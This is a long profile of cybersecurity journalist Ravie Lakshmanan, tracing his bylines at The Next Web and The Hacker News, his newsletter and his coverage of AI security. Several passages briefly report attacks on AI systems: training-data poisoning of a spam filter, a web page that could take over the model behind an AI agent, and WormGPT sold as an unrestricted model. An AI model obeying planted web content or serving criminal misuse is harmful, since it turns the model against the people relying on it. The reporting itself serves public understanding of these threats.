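# Ravie Lakshmanan: the career of a cybersecurity journalist

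## Who is Ravie Lakshmanan, and what came before The Hacker News?

Ravie Lakshmanan is a cybersecurity journalist for The Hacker News (THN), a news site that Mohit Kumar founded in 2010. The site is unrelated to Hacker News, the discussion forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Lakshmanan started out as a programmer, and by July 2019 was reporting on technology and security for The Next Web (TNW), a technology news site based in Amsterdam.

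Dated bylines, the lines on articles that name their authors, are the best evidence for a career like this one because they show who wrote what and when. A series of them shows a reporter's beat, the subject the reporter regularly covers. Lakshmanan has also worked in open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation that uses publicly available information such as social media accounts, public registers and satellite pictures.

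There are no dated bylines available from before 2019, so nearly everything about those years comes from a short, undated biography on Lakshmanan's own website. The biography is good evidence for the list of employers, which a journalist has little reason to get wrong, but poor evidence for when any of the jobs began or ended.

### Education and early jobs

Lakshmanan earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Amrita School of Engineering in India, and worked as a software programmer for Infosys, the Indian IT services company, and for the investment bank Goldman Sachs. He also earned a dual master's degree in journalism and computer science at Columbia University in New York. The programming jobs probably came before Columbia, since his biography moves straight from graduation to journalism.

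The first journalism job listed in Lakshmanan's biography is at Financial Planning, a US trade publication for financial advisers, where Lakshmanan was a data journalist and reporter covering financial technology, cryptocurrencies and wealth management. Lakshmanan also lists reporting for the finance titles On Wall Street and Bank Investment Consultant. None of this was security reporting. The biography then lists a return to programming, as a software engineer building news products for Scroll.in, an Indian news site.

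In an undated biography, Lakshmanan describes a current job as a senior OSINT analyst at Logically, a company that tracks misinformation and disinformation, and as a researcher into both. The same sentence mentions Lakshmanan's security and privacy coverage for THN, so the biography must have been written or last revised after that work began, and the two jobs must have overlapped for a while. Without a date, the biography doesn't establish that Lakshmanan still works at Logically. A Logically Facts staff profile, *Ishaana Aiyanna*, gives some idea of what the company's analysts did. It describes a former head of its Indian investigations who trained and managed teams in open-source methods, but does not mention Lakshmanan.

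No dated byline has been found for Financial Planning, Scroll.in or Logically, so the years of that work are unknown. The biography ends with a list of work that runs from Logically through THN and TNW down to Financial Planning. The list appears to be in the usual newest-first order, which would put the finance reporting before TNW. Scroll.in is not on the list, and whether it came before or after TNW is unknown. *The Great Smart Home Race of 2018* appears further down, among student projects and code. The year in its title is consistent with a graduation not long before the first TNW articles, but this is only one title, and the work could have been for a course or a job.

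### Reporting for The Next Web

Lakshmanan's earliest dated article found is *State-sponsored cybercriminals attacked 10,000 Microsoft customers in 2018*, published by The Next Web on 18 July 2019. Microsoft had warned almost 10,000 customers over the previous year that hackers working for governments had targeted them. About 84 percent were business customers. In the short article, Lakshmanan took the figures from a blog post by Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice-president, and added background from the security company CrowdStrike on one of the Russian groups involved.

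The July 2019 article was probably not Lakshmanan's first for TNW. It is at the bottom of page 23 of Lakshmanan's author listing there, which is ordered newest first and continues past that page. Lakshmanan therefore started writing for TNW by July 2019 at the latest.

Page 23 gives a first sample of Lakshmanan's beat at The Next Web. One of its ten headlines covers spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, another Kazakhstan's interception of its citizens' web traffic, and a third the $700 million that the credit bureau Equifax agreed to pay over a data breach. Others are for a guide to watching India's Chandrayaan-2 Moon launch, a story about an Apple patent for a mixed-reality headset, an explainer on a new Chinese stock market and a feature on start-ups in Iraq. The Equifax settlement and the Moon launch both happened on 22 July 2019, so the page dates from within a few days of then.

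By contrast, page 4 of The Next Web's list, from November and December 2019, includes three issues of a security newsletter and entries on an alliance of antivirus companies against stalkerware (software for secretly monitoring another person's phone), a leak of restaurant customers' data, and popular Android apps that ship with old, buggy code. The two entries furthest from security are about a Russian law on pre-installed apps and Google's limits on targeting political ads.

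That looks like a generalist turning into a specialist. But by a plain count of headlines, security and privacy already account for six of the ten in July, against eight of the ten on page 4, and a difference of two in samples of ten could easily be chance. Nine more pages of the listing, spread over the months between, help:

| Approximate date (2019) | Security or privacy headlines, out of ten | Among the rest |
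|---|---|---|
| Mid- to late July (page 23) | 6 | Moon launch, headset patent |
| Late July | 7 | Patients' access to health records |
| Late August to early September | 10 | None |
| Early September | 7 | Preview of an iPhone event |
| Mid-September | 5 | Alexa in Hindi, a Google jobs app |
| Late September | 9 | Facebook dropping "group stories" |
| First half of October | 8 | A Google coding tool for beginners |
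| Second half of October | 8 | Gojek's chief executive joining Indonesia's government |
| Late October | 7 | An NVIDIA image generator |
| Early November | 8 | Search tool for medical records |
| November to December (page 4) | 8 | Pre-installed apps in Russia |

The count is rough because some headlines could go either way. An early September story on The Next Web about Amazon's plan to identify shoppers by their hands, for example, is counted here as neither security nor privacy. Still, 83 of the 110 headlines are about security or privacy, and the share changed little over time, from 35 of 50 on the first five pages to 39 of 50 on the last five. It dropped to half in mid-September, when Lakshmanan covered the untidy release of Apple's iOS 13 and two Google launches in India for The Next Web.

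Lakshmanan was already mainly a security reporter at TNW before joining The Hacker News, from the earliest page that can be dated. Over the autumn, the rest of Lakshmanan's coverage narrowed from subjects such as moon missions and stock exchanges to product news from the large technology companies, whose flaws and leaks also filled the security stories.

There is a much sharper break at the top of page 4, where issues 7, 6 and 5 of the newsletter appear in a row with no news stories between them. The newsletter came out every two weeks from 26 September, so issue 5 was due on 21 November and issue 7 on 19 December. If every page of the listing holds ten entries, as all eleven of these do, pages 4 to 23 cover about 200 pieces, nearly all from the eighteen weeks between mid-July and late November. Lakshmanan was therefore publishing about eleven pieces a week, or two every working day, before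 the news stories stopped.

They do not seem to have started again. Pages 1 to 3 have room for thirty newer entries, and issues 8 to 36 of the newsletter would account for twenty-nine of them. So from the end of November 2019, Lakshmanan's work for TNW was almost entirely a fortnightly security newsletter.

### *Pardon the Intrusion*

Lakshmanan launched the newsletter on 24 September 2019 with *Introducing Pardon the Intrusion, our new cybersecurity newsletter*, published by The Next Web. Lakshmanan opened the announcement with the mathematician John von Neumann, who speculated in 1949 that computer programs could reproduce themselves, and then observed that "breaches and hacks are now a dime a dozen". Subscribers were promised the main security stories every two weeks, along with new research, the worst attacks, the "biggest cyberbaddies" and an explanation of why it all mattered to them.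 The newsletter was plainly meant for ordinary people with phones and online accounts rather than for security engineers.

TNW already had several newsletters. Its listing alternates Lakshmanan's issues with Cara Curtis's *Byte Me*, and the titles there and elsewhere show which subjects Lakshmanan kept returning to. One was the weakness of text messages as a way to verify who is logging in. Issue 3 is titled "it's 2FA or bust" (2FA is two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password), and issue 20 is titled "SMS authentication needs to go". Issue 28 covered what to do when the phone that receives the codes is stolen. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, appears in the titles of issues 7, 18, 25 and 29. Other issues dealt with location trackers, face recognition, wearables and the July 2020 takeover of prominent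 Twitter accounts, which Lakshmanan described to readers as Twitter's most serious hack. Two of the early issues were about AI.

Each issue opened with a short essay on a recent event, which was not always the subject in the title. The Next Web's *Pardon the Intrusion #16* (April 2020) has phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords) in its title, but begins with Apple and Google's plan to trace contacts of people with COVID-19 through Bluetooth signals between phones. *Pardon the Intrusion #18* (May 2020) takes its title from Marcus Hutchins, "the ransomware hero", but opens with surveillance law. Lakshmanan contrasted a US Senate vote to let police collect browsing records without a warrant with a German court ruling that the country's foreign intelligence agency could no longer spy on the world's internet traffic without any restrictions.

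Lakshmanan more often opened with privacy. The Next Web's *Pardon the Intrusion #29* (2020) starts with the Indian mobile operator Airtel, whose privacy policy had let it collect customers' sexual orientation, genetic information and political opinions and share them with other companies. *Pardon the Intrusion #25* (2020) instead starts with the first known ransomware, a 1989 program on floppy disks that targeted the healthcare sector and counted how many times a computer had started up.

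The Next Web's *Pardon the Intrusion #33*, posted online on 21 December 2020, shows the whole format. Its essay is about SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software other organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders had slipped malicious code into that software, which SolarWinds then sent to nearly 18,000 customers as a routine update. The victims included several US government departments. Before getting to the details, Lakshmanan explains the logic of this kind of breach, called a supply-chain attack, in which breaking into one supplier exposes all the customers that trust it.

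Lakshmanan reported that several news organisations blamed the attack on APT29, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, but that there was no concrete evidence yet tying it to any particular group. The security company Volexity had named the attackers Dark Halo.

The essay ends with Lakshmanan complaining that little had been done to prevent attacks through trusted software since NotPetya and the attack that used the clean-up tool CCleaner. This worried Lakshmanan more than the skill of the SolarWinds attack. The essay offers no evidence of this inaction and doesn't describe what companies or governments had tried. Lakshmanan had begun covering the subject more than a year before SolarWinds. In October 2019 The Next Web ran Lakshmanan's story on a French warning about supply chains after an attack on Airbus, and later that month it ran another on break-ins at Avast and NordVPN.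 A third story there, in early November, treated ransomware at a Spanish IT firm as part of the same series of attacks.

A news list headed "What's trending in security?" follows the essay, and in issue 33 it has twelve items. One is about three men who cracked a 51-year-old cipher of the Zodiac Killer, and another is about a former Cisco engineer sentenced to two years in prison for deleting 16,000 Webex accounts. A third, which follows up a story Lakshmanan had covered in July 2019, is about the big browser makers blocking a certificate that Kazakhstan was using to read its citizens' web traffic. Eleven items end with a credit to whoever published the news first, whether an outlet such as ZDNet or Ars Technica or the company behind the research. The twelfth just lists the fortnight's breaches. Most of the letter was therefore a digest of other people's reporting, and Lakshmanan's own contribution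 was the essay and the choice of items.

The last section is the "Data Point". In issue 33, The Next Web printed figures from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, showing a record 17,537 flaws in 2020, up slightly from 17,306 the year before. Lakshmanan also gave the breakdown by severity, which makes the record less alarming. High-severity flaws fell from 4,337 to 4,177, and medium-severity ones from 10,956 to 10,767. All of the increase came from low-severity flaws, which rose from 2,013 to 2,593, though Lakshmanan didn't point this out.

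The newsletter kept well to its fortnightly schedule. Counting in fortnights from 26 September 2019 puts issue 33 on Thursday 17 December 2020, four days before the date on the web version. The text dates the discovery of the SolarWinds breach to "earlier this week", which fits the 17th better than the 21st. TNW probably emailed the newsletter first and posted it online afterwards.

Lakshmanan ended issue 33 by promising to return in two weeks, and more issues followed. The Next Web's *Pardon the Intrusion #35* (2021), from January, opens with WhatsApp's retreat, for the time being, from new terms that would have let it share users' phone numbers and locations with Facebook. The Next Web then lists issue 36, "Privacy isn't a one time thing", which would have gone out around the end of January or early in February 2021. No later issue or farewell has turned up. The author listing has thirty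 places above issue 7, so the series can have reached number 37 at most, provided The Next Web listed every issue.

In his biography, Lakshmanan also lists a second newsletter, *Zero-day*, separately from his TNW work and describes it only as a cybersecurity newsletter. (A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix for it.) *Zero-day* appears just above TNW in a list that seems to run from newest to oldest, so it may have come after *Pardon the Intrusion*, perhaps as a replacement. No dated issue has surfaced, so it is unclear when *Zero-day* began, how long it ran or who published it.

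## What does Lakshmanan do at The Hacker News?

At The Hacker News, Lakshmanan writes short news articles about cyberattacks for people who work in security. He usually gets the facts from security companies, the organisations attacked, and governments, rather than uncovering the attacks himself. He condenses the information, adds background and links to the original.

### The site

In a post for its second birthday, The Hacker News said that Mohit Kumar had founded it on 1 November 2010. It called itself the first website devoted to hacking and security news, and claimed support from security experts and members of "underground hacking groups". A couple of weeks later, in November 2012, it ran a first-person account of a flaw that the writer had reported to Google.

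THN now looks much more like a trade publication. Its *About* page gives self-reported figures of 50 million readers a year, with 70 percent of visitors coming from North America and Europe, and describes an audience of professionals such as security chiefs, IT executives and government agency leaders. The page also describes THN as an "independent outlet" but doesn't name an owner, so it is unclear whether Kumar still owns it. THN publishes articles, while users of the similarly named forum post links to other sites and discuss them.

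Lakshmanan writes for more specialized readers at The Hacker News (THN) than he did at The Next Web, and this affects his work. At The Next Web, he wrote about the theft of payment details from customers of the department store Macy's and an Instagram crackdown on an app that let people stalk private profiles. A THN article can include a list of the commands that a piece of malware accepts, which is useful mainly to people who defend company networks.

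### When the move happened

Neither an announcement of Lakshmanan's move to The Hacker News nor a dated first article has turned up. The evidence shows only that Lakshmanan was there by certain dates.

Lakshmanan was probably writing for The Hacker News (THN) by the end of March 2022, although the firmest early date is 3 March 2025, the date of a "THN Weekly Recap" that appears under his name on a news page run by Silent Push, a security company. The evidence for 2022 comes from The Cyber Post, a site that republishes security news. Its *Indian Govt Orders Organizations to Report Security Breaches Within 6 Hours* appears with the opening lines of three undated stories under his byline, which can be roughly dated by the events they cover. In late March 2022, Okta, which provides login services, named a supplier involved in a security incident, and that April the payments company Block and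 the code-hosting service GitHub disclosed breaches. The excerpts don't name the original publisher, but it is likely THN, since The Cyber Post's *Chinese Hackers Backdoored MiMi Chat App to Target Windows, Linux, macOS Users* page has Lakshmanan's stories next to one credited to "The Hacker News".

The last known issue of the TNW newsletter probably went out around the end of January 2021. That leaves a gap of about fourteen months in the evidence, though Lakshmanan may have kept working during that time.

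Lakshmanan's jobs at TNW and THN seem at least as likely to have overlapped as not. After his TNW news stories stopped in November 2019, the fortnightly newsletter would have left him plenty of time for another employer. He later worked for THN and Logically at the same time. But this evidence is circumstantial, and a single THN byline from 2020 would be stronger than all of it.

### Job title

Lakshmanan calls himself a "Cybersecurity Reporter" in the undated biography. No page found so far on The Hacker News lists a title for him. Two articles from autumn 2026 show his name with only a date and subject tags such as "Malware / Social Engineering".

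The Hacker News's contact page lists three addresses for tips: a general one, Lakshmanan's, and one for "Mohit", presumably Kumar. Lakshmanan is one of only two named people who receive tips, which suggests he is trusted in a newsroom that may well be small, but it doesn't show that he is an editor or manages anyone.

The author field in the code of both 2026 pages contains "The Hacker News", although the articles themselves carry Lakshmanan's name. A program that used this field to count his articles would credit them to the publication.

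### How an article is put together

A good example of the method is *Bitter Hackers Deploy New PapRAT Backdoor in Cyberespionage Campaign Targeting South Asia*, which The Hacker News published on 9 November 2026. PapRAT is malware that lets an attacker control someone else's computer remotely, and Bitter is the group using it.

Lakshmanan opens by naming the group, Bitter, and listing six other names for it, including APT-C-08, Hazy Tiger and TA397. Security companies track attackers separately and make up their own names for them, so a reader whose supplier writes about TA397 needs the list to recognize the group. The name "Bitter" links to a June 2025 THN story about the group.

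The second paragraph is a quotation from Cara Lin, a researcher at the security company Fortinet, who summarises what the malware can do. Lakshmanan links the word "said" to Fortinet's published report on the attack. He then describes the three ways the attackers delivered their malicious files, explains what happened next, and lists the malware's commands. Near the end, he notes that PapRAT installs an older program that Bitter is known to use, and links to THN's December 2024 story about it. He gives his own assessment in one sentence, saying that the group is still improving its tools. The article closes with Fortinet's advice to be careful with certain kinds of unexpected files.

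The body of the article has three links, one to Fortinet and two to THN. Every quotation comes from Fortinet, and no other researcher comments. Lakshmanan doesn't say how many organisations the attackers targeted, which countries they were in, or why Fortinet thinks Bitter was responsible. The older program is the closest thing to evidence of Bitter's involvement, but readers have to make that connection themselves.

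Lakshmanan wrote a richer article seven weeks earlier, on 21 September. The Hacker News' *Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach* (2026) covers a North Korean group that breaks into companies by inviting their developers to fake job interviews. Like the later article, it lists aliases and has one main threat report, this time from the security company SentinelOne, and it quotes three SentinelOne researchers by name. But Lakshmanan also links to work by the blockchain analysts Chainalysis, to the security consultancy NCC Group's study of a theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and to an incident report from LayerZero, whose technology was involved in another of the group's attacks. At least six links lead to earlier THN stories, the oldest from July 2023. The reader learns what happened to one Indian company and how it fits into several years of thefts.

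Lakshmanan quotes a 2023 warning from GitHub about the group's usual targets but links to THN's own story from the time, so a reader who wants GitHub's words in context has to go through a second article.

A 2022 Lakshmanan story, excerpted on The Cyber Post's *Several Cyber Attacks Observed Leveraging IPFS Decentralized Network* page, opens with a Chinese group "known as Stone Panda", which "has been observed" using a new method against Japanese targets. The PapRAT article opens with the same formula four years later. The formula is handy, but it leaves out who did the observing, which the PapRAT article makes clear only in its second paragraph.

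The sources vary more than the wording. For seven of Lakshmanan's stories, it is possible to tell where the main facts came from:

| Date | Subject | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Attacks by the LAPSUS$ hacking group | Okta, one of the companies affected, and outside researchers |
| April 2022 | Customer reports taken from Cash App Investing | Block, which owns it |
| April 2022 | Private data downloaded with stolen access tokens | GitHub |
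| August 2022 | Fraudulent text messages to Cloudflare staff and their families | Cloudflare |
| October 2022 | US charges over the Raccoon Stealer malware | US authorities |
| September 2026 | Breach of an Indian IT company | SentinelOne |
| November 2026 | PapRAT | Fortinet |

The 2022 dates are again those of the events. Only the two articles from 2026 are clearly based on a security company's threat report, though three of the 2022 stories, about Stone Panda and two criminal operations, probably were too. Seven stories are too few to show a trend, but they do show that Lakshmanan has also worked from the statements of hacked companies. Those companies want an attack to look small, whereas a security company gains if it looks serious. Block, for instance, disclosed that a former employee had downloaded reports from its investing service, but Lakshmanan had to describe the reports as "unspecified".

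### Relying on companies that sell security

The method has advantages. Fortinet and SentinelOne can take malware apart and watch it spread across their customers' computers, which a reporter with several stories to write can't do. Lakshmanan turns their findings into stories that a busy reader can finish in a few minutes. He also seems to work quickly. In the 2022 stories, he wrote that Okta named its supplier "on Wednesday", GitHub made its announcement "on Friday" and Cloudflare made its "on Tuesday". News writers normally use a weekday without a date only for events from the past week.

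The links show readers where an article's information came from, but they don't independently confirm it. The link in the PapRAT article, for example, leads to Fortinet's own, longer account of the same events.

The PapRAT article has no second source for Fortinet's claims, which matters more for some claims than for others. A reporter takes little risk in repeating what Fortinet says the malware does, because other companies could get hold of it and show if Fortinet were wrong. A second source would help most with claims about who was behind an attack and how widespread it is. It is much harder for outsiders to check who was behind an attack, because the answer often rests on data that only one company has. A company's view of how widespread an attack is depends on where its customers are.

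Two other THN stories differ in how they present uncertainty about who was behind an attack. Neither excerpt has a byline, so they are evidence about the site and not about Lakshmanan. In June, The Hacker News (2025) reported on a group that the Slovak security company ESET considers part of a known Iranian operation, and included ESET's qualifier, "medium confidence." A month earlier, The Hacker News' *Iranian Hackers Maintain 2-Year Access to Middle East CNI* (2025) had blamed Iran in the headline and the first sentence. According to the text, Fortinet had noticed that the attackers' methods overlapped with those of a known Iranian group. That is a weaker claim than the headline's, although Fortinet may have had other evidence.

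None of the Lakshmanan stories above shows any sign of an interview. The PapRAT article attributes its quotations to Fortinet's report, and those in the Jade Sleet article seem to come from SentinelOne's, apart from GitHub's 2023 warning, which Lakshmanan took from earlier THN coverage. Some material does reach THN directly, since the site asks for leaks, offers sources encrypted contact, and says ESET "shared" its report with it. These are a handful of articles from several years of work, so Lakshmanan may well have done original reporting there, but no example has turned up.

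The Hacker News invites readers to email the newsroom if it "got something wrong", but it doesn't explain on its contact page whether or how it tells readers about corrections.

The industry that supplies THN with threat reports also buys its advertising. Under THN's *Advertising Deliverables Guidelines*, a security company can pay for an "Organic Article" of 300 to 3,000 words that runs in the main news feed "alongside regular articles". The company writes it in the third person, may include up to three links to its own site, and may not mention competitors. THN reviews these pieces for accuracy and quality before they run. The guidelines detail headlines and image sizes but don't mention a label telling readers that the article is paid for, though THN may add one itself.

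Advertisers can also buy a place in the Weekly Recap, a Monday round-up that Lakshmanan has at least sometimes written. According to the guidelines, they get a spot in the published article and in the email and LinkedIn versions.

None of this is evidence that anyone paid for the PapRAT article, and it doesn't read like an advertisement. Lakshmanan mentions no Fortinet product, and his closing advice applies whichever company's software the reader uses. The more realistic worry is that a site that depends on security companies for both its material and its income has little reason to question whether the threats they describe are worth covering.

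The companies find the coverage useful. The Silent Push page has ten stories under Lakshmanan's name, dated from March to May 2025, presumably because they mention the company or its research. Judging by the headlines, five are about particular attack campaigns, three are about action by US authorities, and two are weekly recaps. The Cyber Post reproduced the openings of at least eight of his stories in 2022. Both sites kept his byline, but there are no figures for how many people read his work.

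## When did AI become part of Lakshmanan's reporting?

Lakshmanan was covering AI as a security problem by September 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The earliest AI story at THN that can be tied to him is from March 2023. By then he had already reported on AI fraud and written two newsletter essays on AI security, which includes both the security of AI systems and the use of AI by attackers and defenders.

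### Student projects and a faked voice

Lakshmanan's interest in algorithms probably goes back further still, to university. The biography on Lakshmanan's website lists "algorithmic accountability and fairness in intelligent systems" as a current interest. Algorithmic accountability concerns who is responsible for the decisions that software makes about people. The biography's date is unknown, so this line alone doesn't show that the interest is older than 2023.

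The projects listed further down are better evidence. One, *Online Reputations and Beyond*, is about "intelligent recruiting platforms" and whether anyone holds their algorithms to account. Others are small exercises in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples: a spam filter, a program that sorts pictures, a neural network that shortens news articles and an analysis of the mood of US presidential candidates' tweets. They look like coursework and, if so, predate the TNW job. Only the titles are known, but they suggest that Lakshmanan built simple models before he reported on them, and that his first worry about AI was unfairness rather than crime.

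The first dated AI security story is *Fraudsters deepfake CEO's voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2019), which TNW published on 2 September. Criminals used commercially available software to imitate the voice of the head of a German company. They told the chief executive of its British subsidiary, an energy firm, to send $243,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. He refused their request for a second payment. An insurer covered the loss.

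Lakshmanan took the facts from the Wall Street Journal, which had reported the case as the first of its kind, and added his own prediction that such crimes would become more frequent if they worked. He also advised companies to confirm spoken instructions by another route, such as email. He was less careful with a statistic from Pindrop, a company that sells protection against voice fraud, that one call in 638 was synthetic. The article doesn't explain how so many calls could be fake when the crime had only one reported victim.

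TNW's *All Articles By Ravie Lakshmanan* confirms the byline and shows the story filed under "Artificial intelligence". The other nine headlines on that page are about leaks, spyware, ransomware and privacy. AI was an uncommon subject in his security reporting in 2019.

### Two newsletters on AI

Two months later, Lakshmanan opened two consecutive issues of his fortnightly newsletter, *Pardon the Intrusion*, with essays on AI. TNW's *Newsletter* page lists them under his name as "Smart malware?" (issue 4) and "In AI we trust" (issue 5). These essays are the clearest statements of his own views on AI found so far.

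Issue 4 has no visible date on TNW, but it quotes a tweet from 5 November 2019 and probably came out around 8 November, two weeks before issue 5. In it, Lakshmanan begins with useful applications of AI, from detecting cancer to recommending what to watch, and then argues that criminals are also using it to target people with malware and power their campaigns.

He then turns to the weaknesses of AI itself. A model learns from examples, so anyone who can tamper with the examples can corrupt the model, and he asks readers to imagine this happening to a spam filter. A company that relies on AI for protection must therefore protect the AI too. Lakshmanan wants developers to include hostile examples in training and to use three techniques: generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other; differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person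 in its data; and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The last two mainly keep data secret, so they do less to address corrupted data. He concludes that people who want to trust AI with a job have to make sure it is doing the job properly.

In TNW's *Pardon the Intrusion #5* (22 November 2019), Lakshmanan asked Adrien Gendre, chief solution architect at the email security company Vade Secure, how to build a model that can spot malware when malware keeps changing. Gendre said that models lose predictive power when malware's signatures (its telltale patterns) change often, so developers should define malicious behaviour instead. He also wanted models to train on hostile examples, and said that a large amount of data doesn't help unless its quality is checked.

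Vade Secure sold email protection that relied on prediction, so Gendre had a commercial reason to say that AI works when it is well made. Lakshmanan's own conclusion was more cautious. He wrote that before adopting AI for security, businesses need to understand how it is used, whether it is efficient and whether its makers have built it properly. He doesn't explain how a business without its own experts could find that out. This is the only interview by Lakshmanan found in his work for either site.

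### AI stories at The Hacker News

The earliest relevant story at THN dates from October 2020, and Lakshmanan may or may not have written it. The Hacker News (2020) reported on the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that Microsoft had put together with the research organisation MITRE and several companies. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

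No byline is available for this article, but some of it reads a lot like issue 4 of the newsletter. Both mention AI's many "novel applications", then criminals who use AI to "power" their attacks, then poisoned training data. If Lakshmanan wrote it, he was at THN about a year and a half before the earliest date that other evidence supports, and while he was still writing the TNW newsletter. The phrases are common enough in security writing that a colleague could easily have used them, so the resemblance is only a hint that he wrote it.

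The first AI story at THN that can be tied to Lakshmanan is about a leak at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Reveals Redis Bug Behind ChatGPT User Data Exposure Incident*, Lakshmanan (2023) reported that a bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details, though not full card numbers, of 1.2 percent of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, during nine hours on 20 March. The original in The Hacker News (2023) also covers a second flaw, which would have let an attacker take over someone's account. OpenAI fixed it within two hours of the researcher Gal Nagli reporting it.

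The byline comes from a copy of the story on the Kowatek blog, dated 25 March 2023. The text is mangled, apparently by machine translation, and gives the name as "Rabbi Lakshmanan", but there is little doubt that this is Ravie Lakshmanan.

The same blog shows why bylines need checking. In July 2023, The Hacker News' *WormGPT* (2023) covered research by the security company SlashNext on a tool advertised on criminal forums for writing fraudulent emails. WormGPT was presented as an unrestricted alternative to the large language models (LLMs) behind products like ChatGPT. A search for Lakshmanan's early AI coverage would pick up this sort of story, but Kowatek's *New AI Tool Allows Cybercriminals to Launch Sophisticated Cyber Attacks* (2023) credits it to "THN", a house byline that names the publication instead of a writer. The blog had kept Lakshmanan's name on the March story, so the house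 byline in July was probably THN's choice rather than a copying error.

Over the next three years, The Hacker News published plenty of AI coverage, but almost none of it can be tied to Lakshmanan. Its *ChatGPT* page lists eighteen articles from September 2023 to June 2026, all without bylines. At least three read like marketing for a security product. One of the news stories, from December 2024, follows up on the March 2023 leak. It reports that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company hadn't notified it of that breach. Lakshmanan would have been an obvious person to write the story, but there is no evidence that he did.

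The only signed item from this period is a weekly recap, which Silent Push's news page lists under Lakshmanan's name for 28 April 2025. The headline includes "AI-Powered Phishing" between a software flaw and "Major Breaches".

The evidence is much better for the autumn of 2026, when his name appears on four AI stories in seven weeks. The earliest is The Hacker News' *Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer* (2026), from 18 September. PhantomRaven is malware that steals login details and other secrets from programmers' computers. It spread through more than 100 malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The security company CrowdStrike concluded from the malware's wordy comments, leftover placeholder code and statistical patterns in the text that the developer had probably used an LLM to write it. The developer claimed to be a bug bounty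 hunter, someone companies reward for reporting their flaws. CrowdStrike had not seen the stolen data on sale and thought the developer used it only to find more rewards to claim.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026) followed on 9 October. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had offered to scan open-source software for flaws for free, and said its models had already found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in important projects. It had reported just over 6,000 of them to the software's maintainers, and 584, about 2% of the candidates, had led to published advisories by 2 October. Lakshmanan gives all three numbers and is careful to write "candidate", which matters because the new service sends out reports that no human has reviewed and that may contain false alarms. Every quotation in the article is from Anthropic.

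*Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* appeared in The Hacker News on 3 November 2026. LLMjacking is the theft of access to a company's LLM account in order to use the model at the company's expense. Google's researchers had seen fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a single day and reach $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves. The thieves had victims in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Google had shared its report with The Hacker News.

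Two days later, Lakshmanan covered a much larger result in The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). OpenAI had used a team of AI agents to look for flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The agents flagged 2,308 suspected flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them in tests and wrote working exploits for 948. Each exploit would give someone with an ordinary account on a computer complete control of it. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit, and used a model that OpenAI hadn't yet released. In June, OpenAI had announced 24 exploits of this kind from an earlier model. The agents also wrote patches, which security researchers were to review before anything went to the Linux maintainers.

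This article has a wider range of sources than the one on Anthropic's scanner. Lakshmanan adds a warning from the security company VulnCheck that AI lets beginners find flaws, and Google figures showing that monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The rise is consistent with AI finding more flaws, but the figures don't show who or what found them.

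Swati Khandelwal has also written about AI for The Hacker News (THN). Khandelwal's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness that could let a web page take over the model behind an AI agent. The table lists the main THN stories in order. The unsigned ones from 2024 and March 2026 come from the site's ChatGPT page.

| Date | Subject | Key figure or outcome | Findings from | Byline |
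|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Catalogue of attacks on machine learning | 25 of 28 businesses lacked tools | Microsoft | Unknown |
| 25 March 2023 | ChatGPT data leak | 1.2% of Plus subscribers | OpenAI | Lakshmanan |
| 15 July 2023 | WormGPT | Advertised on criminal forums | SlashNext | THN |
| 5 March 2024 | Stolen ChatGPT logins for sale | More than 225,000 | Group-IB, a security company | Unknown |
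| 23 December 2024 | Privacy fine for OpenAI | €15 million | Italian regulator | Unknown |
| 30 March 2026 | ChatGPT flaw that could leak conversations | Fixed on 20 February | Check Point, a security company | Unknown |
| 25 August 2026 | Weakness in NVIDIA's NemoClaw | No fix on Windows | Oasis Security | Khandelwal |
| 18 September 2026 | PhantomRaven | More than 100 malicious packages | CrowdStrike | Lakshmanan |
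| 9 October 2026 | Free AI flaw scanner | 29,000 candidate flaws | Anthropic | Lakshmanan |
| 3 November 2026 | LLMjacking | Charges of up to $1 million | Google | Lakshmanan |
| 5 November 2026 | AI-written Linux exploits | 948 in 30 hours | OpenAI | Lakshmanan |

The biggest gap in subject matter is state-backed hackers' use of AI. Lakshmanan often covers these hackers, but no signed story of his on this topic has turned up.

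### A new beat, or the old one with AI in it?

Judging by his signed stories, Lakshmanan seems to have covered AI as part of his existing beat rather than moved to a new one. The ChatGPT leak of 2023 came from an ordinary bug in database software and resembled the data leaks he had covered at TNW. LLMjacking is a form of account theft that runs up a bigger bill. PhantomRaven belongs with the attacks through trusted software that had worried him since 2019, and THN filed it under "Malware / Cybercrime" with no AI label. The other three stories from that autumn carry an AI label alongside an older one, "Vulnerability" or "Cloud Security".

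The weekly recap is a useful check because it covers security news in general. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) of 9 November, under Lakshmanan's byline, leads with a flaw that lets people log in to accounts without a password, followed by a tampered web server program and a bug in the tool that installs software on Debian and Ubuntu. None of these is an AI story, although the recap came out four days after the AI story on the Linux exploits.

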